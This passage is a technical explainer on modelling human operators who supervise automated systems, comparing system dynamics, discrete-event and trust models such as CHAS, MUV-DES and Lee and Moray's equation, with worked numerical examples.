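# Simulating human operators of automated systems before deployment with system dynamics and agent-based models

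## What operator simulation is for and the ideas it rests on

Operator simulation uses a computer model to forecast how a person will perform while supervising an automated system. The model includes both the person and the automation because each affects the other. A busy operator gives the machine worse guidance, and the operator gets busier when the machine performs badly. Most of the research is on aviation and unmanned vehicles, but the same questions arise wherever people supervise machines, including AI agents.

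A typical problem comes from OPS-USERS, a simulator that researchers at MIT used for a series of experiments. One operator guides two unmanned aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft as they search an area for moving targets. The operator does not steer the vehicles, which follow the last task schedule the operator approved. An optimisation program, the automated scheduler, works out a new schedule within seconds, and when a better one is ready, a button flashes green and an alert sounds. The designer has to decide how often to prompt the operator. Rare prompts leave the vehicles following an outdated plan, while frequent ones pull the operator away from identifying targets and approving weapon launches, which the automation cannot do.

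Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could overload the operator and worsen the performance of the whole system. The designer's choice of rate still matters when operators can change it. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts to replan, from 1 to 360 seconds. They used it in 62% of the trials, but the starting value strongly influenced the interval they ended with. The median interval at the end of a mission was 30 seconds when it had started at 30, 45 when it had started at 45, and 68.5 when it had started at 120. Missions that began with faster prompting also went worse.

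### Why simulate the operator

Getting that answer took some 36 hours of participants' time, with each person spending about 75 minutes on the tutorial, the practice session and three missions. Those hours tested only one design feature at three starting values. A designer who wants to vary four features at five values each faces 625 combinations. The trials also couldn't begin until the scheduler and the screens worked, and by then many design decisions are hard to undo.

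Field tests of finished systems are harder still. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive billions of miles to establish its safety statistics. The paper recommends simulation and formal proof to reduce field testing. Both need a model of the machine, its environment and the human. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it. The human is the hardest to model because behaviour depends on psychological and social factors that are hard to describe formally. According to *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), existing military simulations model autonomous vehicles in fine detail but model their operators poorly.

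Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, say such a model should describe how the operator and vehicles behave and predict how a change in the team or the design will alter performance. With a model that does both, a designer could try all 625 combinations without recruiting anyone, then run human trials only on a shortlist. But the model's numbers come from earlier trials with people, which limits how far it can replace new ones. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, concedes that it would be difficult to tune such a model to a revolutionary system that does not yet exist. The model is better suited to modest changes to an existing system, such as a different scheduler.

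### The operator's job and state of mind

In *supervisory control*, automation does the work and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. White's *A Qualitative Systems Dynamic Model of Human Monitoring of Automated systems* reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of the person's job into five stages: planning the task, programming the computer, monitoring it, taking over in an emergency, and learning from experience. The machine may wait for the operator's approval before acting (management by consent), as the scheduler in OPS-USERS does, or go ahead unless the operator objects in time (management by exception). Wang and Kosowski point out that management by consent can overwhelm the operator with approvals, while management by exception encourages people to let decisions through unchecked.

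*Human oversight* is supervision meant to detect and correct errors or harmful actions by the automation. An operator who checks a target's identity before approving a missile launch is exercising oversight, while one who sends the vehicles to search a neglected part of the map is only helping them perform better.

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the automation will do its job, and *reliance* is what the operator does: leaving the task to the automation or stepping in. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because trust alone does not determine reliance. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. The paper uses "calibration" for how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Poor calibration can mean too much trust or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*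 malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*Workload* is the mental effort that tasks demand of the operator. Nobody can observe it directly, so many models instead use *utilisation*, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks. In sixty 20-minute OPS-USERS missions that Clare analysed, average utilisation fell from about 60% at the start to 30% at the end. The measure is crude because it usually leaves out monitoring, so an operator studying the map intently counts as idle.

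*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The usual definition, by the psychologist Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving events, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. An operator might notice that an aircraft has turned for home and realise that it is low on fuel, but fail to foresee that its sector will soon be left uncovered.

*Complacency* is insufficient checking of automation that the operator expects to work. On Eastern Airlines flight 401, the pilots were so occupied by a landing-gear problem that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged, and the 1973 accident report blamed complacency. White also describes an experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which people handled a tracking task and a fuel-management task while watching for engine malfunctions. They caught 70% of the malfunctions when they controlled the tasks by hand and substantially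 fewer under automation. They did much better when watching the engine was their only job. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) similarly concluded from the wider literature that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and is not cured by simple practice.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* defines *vigilance* as the ability to keep watching and to detect rare but critical events. A baggage screener needs it to spot a weapon in a bag. Vigilance tends to fade over time. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that Norman Mackworth first studied this decline systematically during the Second World War, after seeing radar operators miss more signals the longer they watched. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall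 in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, finds good agreement on what the word means but none on how the state affects people's ability to detect signals. Anyone who simulates vigilance therefore has to choose a mechanism that other researchers will dispute.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

A system dynamics model consists of quantities that accumulate, called stocks, and the rates that change them, called flows. In a search mission the area already searched is a stock, and the area searched per minute is the flow that fills it. In mathematical terms a stock is the integral of its net flow:

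Stock(t) = Stock(t₀) + ∫ [Inflow(s) − Outflow(s)] ds, taken from t₀ to t.

Trust can be a stock too. Wang and Kosowski give the rule that Clare's model uses, in which trust changes at a rate equal to the gap between perceived capability and current trust, divided by a "trust change time". If that time is four minutes and the computer updates trust once a minute, trust closes a quarter of the gap at each step. In the invented example below, trust starts at 40% and the automation appears 80% reliable until a run of errors at minute 5 cuts its apparent reliability to 30%.

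| Minute | Perceived reliability (%) | Trust (%) | Change over the next minute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 50.0 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 57.5 | +5.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 63.1 | +4.2 |
| 4 | 80 | 67.3 | +3.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 70.5 | −10.1 |
| 6 | 30 | 60.4 | −7.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 39.6 | −2.4 |

The delay in trust adjusting causes most of the harm here. Five minutes after the errors began, trust is still almost ten points above the performance the operator has seen from the automation, and during that time the operator is likely to step in too rarely. A real operator would also need time to notice the errors, which would add a second delay.

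The example contains a balancing loop, which is feedback that opposes a change. As trust approaches perceived reliability, the gap shrinks and the adjustment slows. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. If each prompt from the scheduler takes 12 seconds to handle, prompts every 120 seconds fill 10% of the operator's time, prompts every 45 seconds fill 27%, and prompts every 30 seconds fill 40%, before any other task. If the operator's total workload climbs too high, the operator guides the vehicles badly and the search slows. The operator then trusts the scheduler less and intervenes more, which takes still more time. To identify the type of loop in a diagram, a modeller counts the links in which a rise in one quantity lowers the next. The loop is balancing if the count is odd and reinforcing if it is even or zero.

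An agent-based model starts from individuals. An agent in this sense is a separate unit in the program, human or machine, with its own condition and its own rules for acting on what it meets. A vehicle agent might return to base when its fuel drops below a fifth; an operator agent might ignore low-priority alerts whenever more than three are waiting. The modeller writes no equation for the group as a whole, whose behaviour comes out of the interactions. (Lee and See use "agent" more broadly, for any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf.)

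### Origins

System dynamics began with Jay Forrester at MIT, who published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. Forrester applied ideas from the engineering of feedback controllers to companies. Later modellers extended the method to economics, logistics and the spread of disease.

Research on trust in automation developed separately. In the 1970s, Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with machines, as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied the idea in laboratory experiments from the late 1980s onward, and they and others found that trust has inertia. A fault need not destroy it at once, and it may return slowly after a severe failure. System dynamics represents quantities with inertia as stocks, so the two lines of work fitted together well.

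Researchers took some time to combine these ideas. In 2003 White drew a diagram of the influences on a person monitoring automation, including fatigue, training and the time since the last failure, but lacked the data to turn it into a numerical simulation. Ji Gao and Lee published a computational model of trust and reliance in 2006. Other researchers modeled the operator as a server working through a queue of tasks, without modeling trust explicitly. Clare's CHAS model of 2013 combined trust, workload and performance in one set of feedback loops, and Fei Gao's PAL model of 2016 covered operators who have little to do. Wang and Kosowski later rebuilt both models and obtained similar outputs from the published inputs. This suggests that the models were programmed correctly, but it doesn't show whether real operators behave as the equations require.

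### Replication and prediction

A model replicates data when its output matches the records the modeller used to set its parameters. It predicts when it forecasts data that do not yet exist. Replication is much easier than prediction because errors in one parameter can offset errors in another.

For example, suppose the trust rule above applies to an operator who reports trust of 50% at minute 1 and 57.5% at minute 2, and nobody has measured how reliable the automation seems to that operator. One modeller assumes that perceived reliability is 80% and that trust closes a quarter of the gap each minute. Another assumes that perceived reliability is 65% and that trust closes half the gap. Both models match the two reports exactly, but ten minutes later the first predicts trust of 79% and the second 65%, and the original data cannot show which is right. This difficulty arises in practice. The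 older experiments to which Clare fitted CHAS did not directly measure trust, expectations or perceived performance.

Matching new data tests a model's ability to predict only if the modeller sets the parameters without using those data. Clare ran CHAS against a second OPS-USERS experiment, with 31 different operators, faster vehicles and twice as many targets, but re-estimated some of the parameters from that experiment's results. The match therefore showed that the model's structure could accommodate the new conditions, but not that anyone could have forecast the results. To test prediction, Clare used the model to forecast numerically how changes in training and on-screen information would affect performance, then ran a new experiment and compared its results with the forecasts.

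## Choosing the question and the type of model

Before writing any equations, a modeller must decide which design choice the model will inform, what number will measure success, what period to simulate and what to leave out. For OPS-USERS, the design choice might be how often to prompt the operator to replan, the measure might be the share of the map searched, and the period would be one 20-minute mission.

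The measure needs to be chosen carefully, because a design can satisfy it and still be bad. In Clare's CHAS simulations, half of typical operators would stay below 70% utilisation for a whole mission only if their starting trust was between 80% and 100%. Operators who trust the scheduler that much stay under the limit because they rarely intervene, so a designer who looked only at workload would end up with an operator who hardly supervises.

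The length of the simulated period determines what the modeller can treat as constant. CHAS simulates missions of 10 to 30 minutes in steps of an eighth of a second. An early version let operators get faster at replanning with practice, but Clare later made replanning time constant. That is reasonable for one mission, but not for an operator's first six months in the job.

### What goes inside the model

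A model boundary chart lists what the model calculates, what the modeller supplies from outside and what the model ignores. Modellers call the first two groups endogenous and exogenous. This is a shortened version of Clare's chart for CHAS:

| Calculated by the model | Supplied from outside | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Size of the map, speed of the automated search | Vehicle failures, weather, communication delays |
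| Trust in the scheduler | Starting trust, time to adjust trust | Lapses of vigilance when there is little to do |
| Workload | Time to replan, load from other tasks | Other operators |
| Perceived and expected performance | Starting expectations, time to notice a change | Details of the operator's screen |
| Rate of interventions | Effect of trust on that rate | Destruction of hostile targets |

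Everything in the middle column stays as the modeller set it throughout the mission. For example, a simulated operator adjusts trust at the same speed even after watching the scheduler fail badly. Clare says later work should check whether such characteristics ought to vary.

The entries in the right-hand column limit the questions the model can answer. Leaving out boredom was sensible because Clare built CHAS for missions with moderate to high workload, but it means CHAS cannot show whether an idle operator would miss an alert. CHAS also cannot estimate how often an operator would approve a strike on the wrong target. To compare two screens, a designer would have to express the difference as one of the numbers supplied to the model, such as the time to notice a change in performance, and measure that number separately.

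Clare checked the chart against six attributes from earlier research, including trust, workload and learning, and judged the boundary adequate. A stricter check is to ask whether each exclusion on the list could reverse the design decision.

### Four types of model

| Type | What it represents | Data it needs | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| System dynamics | Quantities that influence one another over time, such as trust and workload | Starting values, delays and the curves linking the quantities | Which particular task is waiting, and for how long |
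| Discrete-event | Tasks that arrive, queue and get served one at a time | Distributions of arrival and service times | Gradual change between events, such as fading trust |
| Agent-based | Separate people and machines that react to each other | Rules for each individual and evidence of how individuals differ | Tracing a result to its cause, since different rules can produce the same totals |
| Cognitive architecture | The steps of seeing, remembering and acting within one person | A detailed script of the task and timings for each step | Changes in trust and strategy over a whole mission |

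Suppose four alerts arrive together and one is a request to approve a weapon launch. A system dynamics model might record a backlog of four tasks and a rise in workload. It would not normally record which task the operator left until last, whereas a discrete-event model would. An agent-based model could add a second operator who takes over some of the alerts. A cognitive architecture would estimate how many seconds the operator needs to find the right alert, read it and click.

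The best-known tools of this last type are GOMS, which breaks a task into goals and elementary operations, and ACT-R, which simulates memory and attention in more detail. Clare rejected both for CHAS for two reasons. They can accurately predict how long an expert takes to use an interface, but such models often leave out novices, fatigue, mistakes and past experience with the automation. They also seldom describe judgment under uncertainty, which operators need to decide when to overrule a scheduler. The criticism about mistakes applies more to GOMS than to ACT-R, in which a memory retrieval can fail or return the wrong item.

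### The arithmetic of a queue

A discrete-event model treats the operator as a server, like a clerk at a counter. If tasks arrive at an average rate λ and each takes an average time S, utilisation is

ρ = λS.

With a 20-second task every 40 seconds, utilisation is 50%. If the gaps between tasks and the service times both vary randomly (formally, if both follow exponential distributions), and the operator takes tasks in order, the average wait before the operator starts on a task is

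W = ρS / (1 − ρ).

At 50% utilisation the wait is 20 seconds. If tasks arrive every 25 seconds, utilisation rises to 80% and the wait to 80 seconds. If they arrive every 22 seconds, utilisation is 91% and the wait is 200 seconds. That last change adds only 11 points to utilisation but two minutes to the wait, so a designer who watches only utilisation can miss when the wait starts to climb steeply.

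Variation in task length also lengthens the queue. If every task in the example took exactly 20 seconds, the waits would be half as long. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, simulated this effect with three vehicles whose tasks took 28 seconds on average. Widening the differences between the vehicles' average task times left utilisation unchanged, but waits grew once those averages were further apart than about 17, 28 and 39 seconds.

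The formula assumes that tasks keep arriving however long the queue is. This is often false for unmanned vehicles, because an aircraft waiting for someone to examine the picture it took does not fly on and take another. Modellers therefore usually simulate the queue instead.

### Nehme's model

In Nehme's simulation, MUV-DES, tasks come from three sources: vehicles that need help, operators who decide to change a plan, and unexpected events in the environment, such as a new threat area. Each kind of task has its own distributions of arrival and service times. A queueing rule determines which task comes next. An urgent task can go to the front of the queue but cannot interrupt the one in progress.

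An ordinary queue assumes that the operator notices every task at once. Nehme added a delay for lost situation awareness:

time until the operator notices the next task = time the vehicle can work alone + penalty(ρ).

The penalty follows a U-shaped curve as utilisation rises, because very busy operators have no time to keep track of the mission and idle ones stop paying attention. In Nehme's data, the delay was shortest at 60–70% utilisation.

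To test the model, Nehme had 74 people each spend ten minutes supervising five simulated vehicles and searching their camera images for objects. One group had five identical aircraft, and the other two had increasingly mixed teams of aircraft and underwater vehicles. Given inputs measured in each group, the model produced average scores, waiting times and utilisation that all fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the data. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, report that linking utilisation to delay improved both replication and prediction. The evidence is better for overload than for boredom, since Nehme found that at low utilisation the delay seemed to depend on other factors too.

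Nehme also used data from the middle group to forecast results for the other two. The forecasts for identical aircraft fell within the confidence intervals. Those for the most mixed team were less accurate, especially on score and utilisation. Nehme traced the error to operators changing their priorities and the time they spent on each task, both of which the model had assumed would stay the same.

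MUV-DES is useful for locating delays. In one team, image-search tasks waited 39.5 seconds on average, with 28% of the wait due to lost situation awareness and 72% to queueing. Nehme then changed one input at a time. The queueing delay fell by 71% with the search time halved, 47% with the arrival rate halved, 40% with one vehicle removed, and 32% with searches given priority. A designer with money for only one improvement would therefore choose a tool that helps operators search faster.

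### Crandall and Cummings' model

The model that Crandall and colleagues built is also a discrete-event simulation, but it draws on recorded behaviour. It uses four random processes:

- how a vehicle's state changes while the operator attends to it
- how its state changes while the operator neglects it
- how long the operator takes to turn to another vehicle
- which vehicle the operator chooses.

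The program draws each next step from logs of real missions, favouring moments when the vehicles were in a similar state and a similar amount of time had passed.

In the experiment, 64 people each directed a team of two to eight simulated robots that had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it exploded. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a map, a task that stood in for analysing an image. The researchers built the model from the 16 people who had no extra help, then forecast the results for the others. One group had a visual aid that suggested cities. A separate trial had shown that the aid saved about five seconds per search, so the researchers shortened the searches in the logs and reran the simulation. They also scaled the forecasts to correct for errors the model had made in the original condition. All the forecasts for this group fell within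 the 95% intervals.

The model's forecasts were less accurate when robots could choose their own destinations, subject to the operator's veto. It forecast that small teams would lose fewer robots, but they lost more, and for two-robot teams the forecast fell outside the interval. The researchers suggest, without evidence, that operators trusted the robots too much. The model has no trust variable, so it could not have predicted this effect.

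In a follow-up test with 12 people, Crandall and colleagues let software pick which robot the operator should help next. The model overestimated how many objects people would collect and forecast more than twice as many lost robots as there were. Part of the reason was that each interaction took about 1.6 seconds longer, apparently because people needed time to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. With the correct times, the forecasts fell well within the intervals. But the researchers learned those times from the trial itself, so a designer who wants to avoid running a trial would not have them.

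### MUV-DES against CHAS

Clare ran both MUV-DES and CHAS on the OPS-USERS experiment in which prompts to replan came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 30 seconds, MUV-DES was closer to the operators' average utilisation, which CHAS overestimated. At 45 seconds, both were slightly off but within the 95% confidence interval. Both correctly showed utilisation falling when prompts were less frequent.

This is a weak test of either model because it compares two averages, and both models had taken inputs from the same experiment. It also favours MUV-DES, because utilisation is arrival rate multiplied by service time. A queueing model given measured values for both should come close to the measured utilisation even if its account of the operator's mind is wrong.

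Clare nevertheless preferred CHAS for questions about trust and continuous performance. CHAS includes the feedback between trust, workload and performance. It also continuously tracks the area searched, while MUV-DES measures performance through separate events such as identifying a target. Nehme had acknowledged that MUV-DES did not model trust and did not fully represent how its input variables affect one another.

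The preference is justified as a choice between these two programs, because CHAS can simulate what happens when training lowers operators' initial trust and MUV-DES has no input for that change. But the comparison does not show that CHAS's predictions are right, because it tested neither trust nor area searched. It is also little evidence about the two methods in general, since a programmer could add a trust variable to MUV-DES and use it to set how often operators change a plan. MUV-DES already has one feedback loop, in which utilisation affects delays and delays affect when later tasks arrive.

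Clare also argues that CHAS lets a designer identify the reasons for good or bad performance more precisely. That may be true for trust, but Nehme's breakdown of the 39.5-second wait is already a precise enough diagnosis for a designer.

### Which human attributes each type has captured

Wang and Kosowski reviewed system dynamics and discrete-event models for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They found that both kinds represent interventions, workload, attention and situation awareness, though in different ways. In the system dynamics models, workload changes how fast the operator completes tasks, while in the discrete-event models it adds waiting time.

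System dynamics and discrete-event models differ in how they handle trust, learning and teamwork. System dynamics models treat trust as a stock, whereas discrete-event models reflect it only indirectly, through how often operators step in. According to the review, only system dynamics models include human learning, in the sense that simulated operators revise their trust and expectations, not that they become more skilled. Only discrete-event models had covered teamwork. In one, two operators shared a queue, which helped when work was unevenly divided but was unnecessary when the load was even and predictable. *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles* also extends discrete-event simulation to several operators.

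These findings describe what modellers had done by 2019, not what the methods can do. Wang and Kosowski note that nearly all the models came from one group at MIT, so the gaps may reflect that group's interests. The review does not compare agent-based models or cognitive architectures.

The review also says that system dynamics needs much less data than discrete-event simulation, which is true of running a model but not of justifying one. A modeller can time how long operators take to approve a plan, but has to estimate how fast they adjust their trust from questionnaires or by fitting the model. Leaving trust out is no safer. The review quotes Forrester's remark that omitting such a variable gives it a value of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong".

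### Making the choice and spotting a bad one

The type of model should depend on what could change the design decision. If a launch approval must never wait more than a minute, the designer needs a discrete-event model, because an average backlog cannot show whether one approval waited too long. If the designer is worried that a few early errors will make operators distrust the scheduler and overload themselves, system dynamics is the natural choice. Agent-based models require extra assumptions, but they are worth using when the outcome depends on differences between individuals or on how they react to each other. A cognitive architecture may be enough for choosing between two screen layouts. If a decision depends on both queues and trust, a modeller can combine methods. If two types would work equally well, the better choice is the one whose inputs the team can measure.

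One sign of a wrong choice is that the model fits the old system well but its forecasts fail when the automation changes. This happened in the studies by Nehme and by Crandall and colleagues, where operators changed their behaviour but the models treated it as fixed.

Too little variation is another limitation. Scores and waiting times varied less in Nehme's model than among real operators, because every simulated operator used the same priorities and had average reactions. The model could still help compare average performance under two designs, but it would be a poor guide to how the worst operators might perform.

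Sometimes the output is obviously implausible. Clare tried CHAS on a hypothetical swarm that needs time to settle after each command, so frequent interventions harm performance. Simulated performance dropped sharply when starting trust was below 50%, but stopped getting worse below 30%. The decline stopped because the model assumes that interventions lose their effect when the operator is overloaded. That assumption is reasonable for OPS-USERS, but, as Clare acknowledges, an overloaded operator would keep disrupting a swarm.

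A modeller should also be suspicious of any limit added to keep values plausible. CHAS caps utilisation at 100%, which is correct by definition. But it has no queue, so any work beyond the cap disappears, whereas a real operator would still have to deal with it later.

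## Writing trust and reliance as equations

Trust enters a simulation as a number, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, but nobody can measure that number directly. Modellers infer it from what operators report, such as a rating after each trial, and from what they do: how often they intervene, how many recommendations they accept, or how long they leave the automation on. A simple way to link a rating to trust itself is

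y(t) = cT(t) + noise,

where T(t) is trust at time t, y(t) is the rating, and c is a scaling factor. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted this equation to 11 people who supervised a robot arm picking items from grocery shelves while they tracked a moving ball with a mouse. They estimated c at 1.00, and noise with a standard deviation of about half a point on an 11-point scale. The ratings therefore look like a close readout of trust, but the only evidence about the hidden variable was the ratings themselves.

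The wording of the question can also affect trust ratings. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, point out that the best-known early experiment, by John Lee and Neville Moray, told participants to consider the system's predictability and dependability as well as their trust. Those instructions may have made the ratings follow performance more closely than trust would in ordinary work.

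### Lee and Moray's time-series model

Lee and Moray's participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. During a fault, the plant did not deliver the setting the operator had chosen. The researchers then fitted a time-series model, in which each trust rating depends partly on the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the result, which with its products multiplied out is:

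Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t−1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t−1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t−1)

- Trust(t) is the rating for trial t, from 1 to 10.
- Fault(t) is a code for the size of the fault: 0 for none, then 1, 2, 3 and 4 for errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.
- Performance(t) is the output of operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible.

If performance stays at 75% and no faults occur, trust settles at about 8.5. A fault of the largest size that lasts one trial cuts it to 5.6. Trust recovers to 8.0 on the next trial, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43% per trial. If the fault persists, trust falls from 5.6 to 5.1 to 4.8 and levels off near 4.4. A real fault would usually lower performance as well, which would push trust down further. The equation reproduces the inertia that Lee and Moray saw, but most of the trust lost to a single fault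 returns on the next trial.

The model uses data from no further back than the previous trial. According to Raeth and Reising, Moray explained that adding ratings and faults from two or three trials earlier did not improve the fit.

The coefficients are specific to that plant and that pace of work, so the original evidence gives little support for using them elsewhere. Raeth and Reising applied them to a simulated combat flight in steps of 12 seconds, although another researcher, Victor Riley, had observed that the plant simulation ran much more slowly. They also needed a code for complete failure, which Lee and Moray had never tested, and chose 5. Lee suggested that 5 should stand for an error of about 45%. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that no experimental data support their extension of the scale, and they tested the model on invented missions without pilots.

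### Gao and Lee's feedback model

Lee and Moray's equation predicts trust but not whether the operator will use the automation. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that this choice varied with both trust and self-confidence, the operator's confidence in controlling the plant by hand. An operator who moderately trusts an automatic controller may still switch it off if manual control seems better.

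Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this comparison into a simulation. In decision field theory, which comes from psychology, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes. Each outcome shifts their preference slightly, and they decide when the preference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory from single decisions to sequences in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

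The model first updates what the operator believes about the automation's capability. When the operator can observe the automation,

B(n) = B(n−1) + [C(n−1) − B(n−1)] / b₁,

and when the operator cannot,

B(n) = B(n−1) + [B(0) − B(n−1)] / b₀.

Here n counts time steps, B is the belief, B(0) is the initial belief, and C is the true capability. The parameter b₁ describes how poorly the interface conveys that capability. At 1 the operator sees it perfectly, and at 100 the operator barely notices when it changes. The parameter b₀ sets how slowly an operator with no information drifts back to the initial belief. A matching pair of equations covers beliefs about manual control.

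Trust then follows the belief:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + ε(n).

This is the rule for closing a gap that CHAS also uses, with s as the fraction closed at each step and ε(n) as random noise. Self-confidence, SC(n), follows the belief about manual control in the same way. The operator's preference for automation is

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

An operator using the automation switches to manual control when P falls below −θ, and switches back when P rises above θ. The operator stays in the current mode while P is between the two thresholds.

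Gao and Lee tested the model against an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected either automatic or manual control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. Its simulated trust correlated with average trust ratings at between 0.73 and 0.90. The correlations for self-confidence were less consistent, falling to 0.47 in one condition, largely because one participant's confidence collapsed when a fault began.

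These results are replication, since Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit to the same data. In one condition, the chosen settings gave a fit of 79%. Removing the threshold cut the fit to 6%, because simulated operators kept switching between modes, whereas real operators tended to stay in one for a whole trial. Setting s to 1, which removes any inertia in trust beyond that of the beliefs behind it, still gave a fit of 77%. The data on who used the automation are therefore strong evidence for a threshold but weak evidence about how fast trust changes.

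The model's most useful prediction, from Gao and Lee's simulations, is that operators return to repaired automation sooner if they can watch it while in manual control. An air traffic controller who has stopped relying on a radar display can still see it improve, but nobody can tell whether a photocopier's sorting function works without using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why some experiments found a quick return to automation after a fault and others did not. Designers could therefore speed up the return by displaying what the automation would have done, without changing its reliability.

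### Speed against accuracy

These equations represent capability as one number, but an automated aid can be fast and error-prone or slow and accurate. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2019) makes trust depend on both speed and reliability, and models how each operator trades one off against the other.

A weighted average is the simplest way to illustrate the idea:

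perceived performance = w × speed + (1 − w) × accuracy.

Suppose an aid scores 0.9 for speed and 0.6 for accuracy. An operator who gives speed a weight of 0.8 sees performance of 0.84, while one who gives it a weight of 0.2 sees 0.66. Their trust would settle at different levels even though both judged the same machine correctly. A model with a single capability score could represent this difference only as personal bias, and it would forecast badly if operators received new instructions to put accuracy first.

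The researchers calibrated and evaluated the model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a swarm of robots collecting targets. They report that the model closely replicated and predicted how often people relied on the aid and how many targets the swarm collected. Because the data came from one experiment, this result does not establish that the model would work with another aid. Both quantities measure behaviour or its results, so they test the trust variable only indirectly.

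### When failures count for more than successes

Many researchers have found that people lose trust faster than they regain it. Some of that asymmetry appears even in a linear equation. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's model, trust on a scale of about 0 to 10 follows

T(t+1) = 0.92T(t) + effect of the latest event + noise.

On easy tasks the effect is +0.76 when the robot succeeds and −0.38 when it fails. The success looks more powerful, but if trust starts at 7.4, a success raises it by only 0.17 and a failure lowers it by 0.97. Trust that is already high has little room to rise. (The model also gives a positive effect to requests for help, so a robot that asks for help can regain some trust.)

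A *switched-linear* model allows a real difference in how people react to good and bad news. It uses one linear equation when the automation is doing well and another when it is doing badly. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used

T(k+1) = AT(k) + BP(k) + G,

where k is the time step and P is the recent rate of success minus the long-run rate. A is the share of trust carried forward, B is the effect of performance, and G is a constant push up or down. All three change when P crosses zero. Four further modes keep trust from leaving the range of 0 to 100%.

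Their 51 participants supervised a formation of simulated robots looking for 30 survivors. A wide formation moved faster but was worse at confirming survivors, and participants set the width with a slider. They reported each rise or fall in trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted a model to each person and grouped people whose trust decayed in similar ways:

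- 59.2% were *ambivalent*, with similar rates of decay in good and bad periods.
- 32.6% were *pessimistic*, quick to lose trust and slow to gain it.
- 8.2% were *optimistic*, quick to gain it and slow to lose it.

Those percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, with only four in the optimistic group. They total 49, two fewer than took part. Some results are also odd in ways the labels don't reflect. For the ambivalent group, a shortfall in performance had almost three times the effect of an equally large improvement. For the pessimistic group, B was negative in both modes. Read literally, this means that finding survivors faster lowered their trust as long as performance stayed on the same side of zero. More likely, A and G accounted for most of the pattern, leaving B with no simple meaning. Designers should not use those coefficients to predict the effects of better automation.

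A *Bayesian* model treats trust as a belief that accumulated evidence makes firmer. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which act as running scores for good and bad experiences:

T = α / (α + β).

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. If w_f is larger, failures carry more weight. As the scores grow, any single event matters less, so trust stabilises. With constant reliability r, it approaches

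r·w_s / [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f].

If the automation succeeds 90% of the time, with w_s at 20 and w_f at 50, trust levels off at 78%. The growing scores are a problem for models of rare emergencies. After a thousand smooth trials, even a disastrous failure would barely move trust unless the modeller gave it a much larger weight.

### A worked example

Suppose trust is 0.7 when a fault occurs, and ten fault-free steps follow. The gap-closing rule becomes

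new trust = old trust + g × (outcome − old trust),

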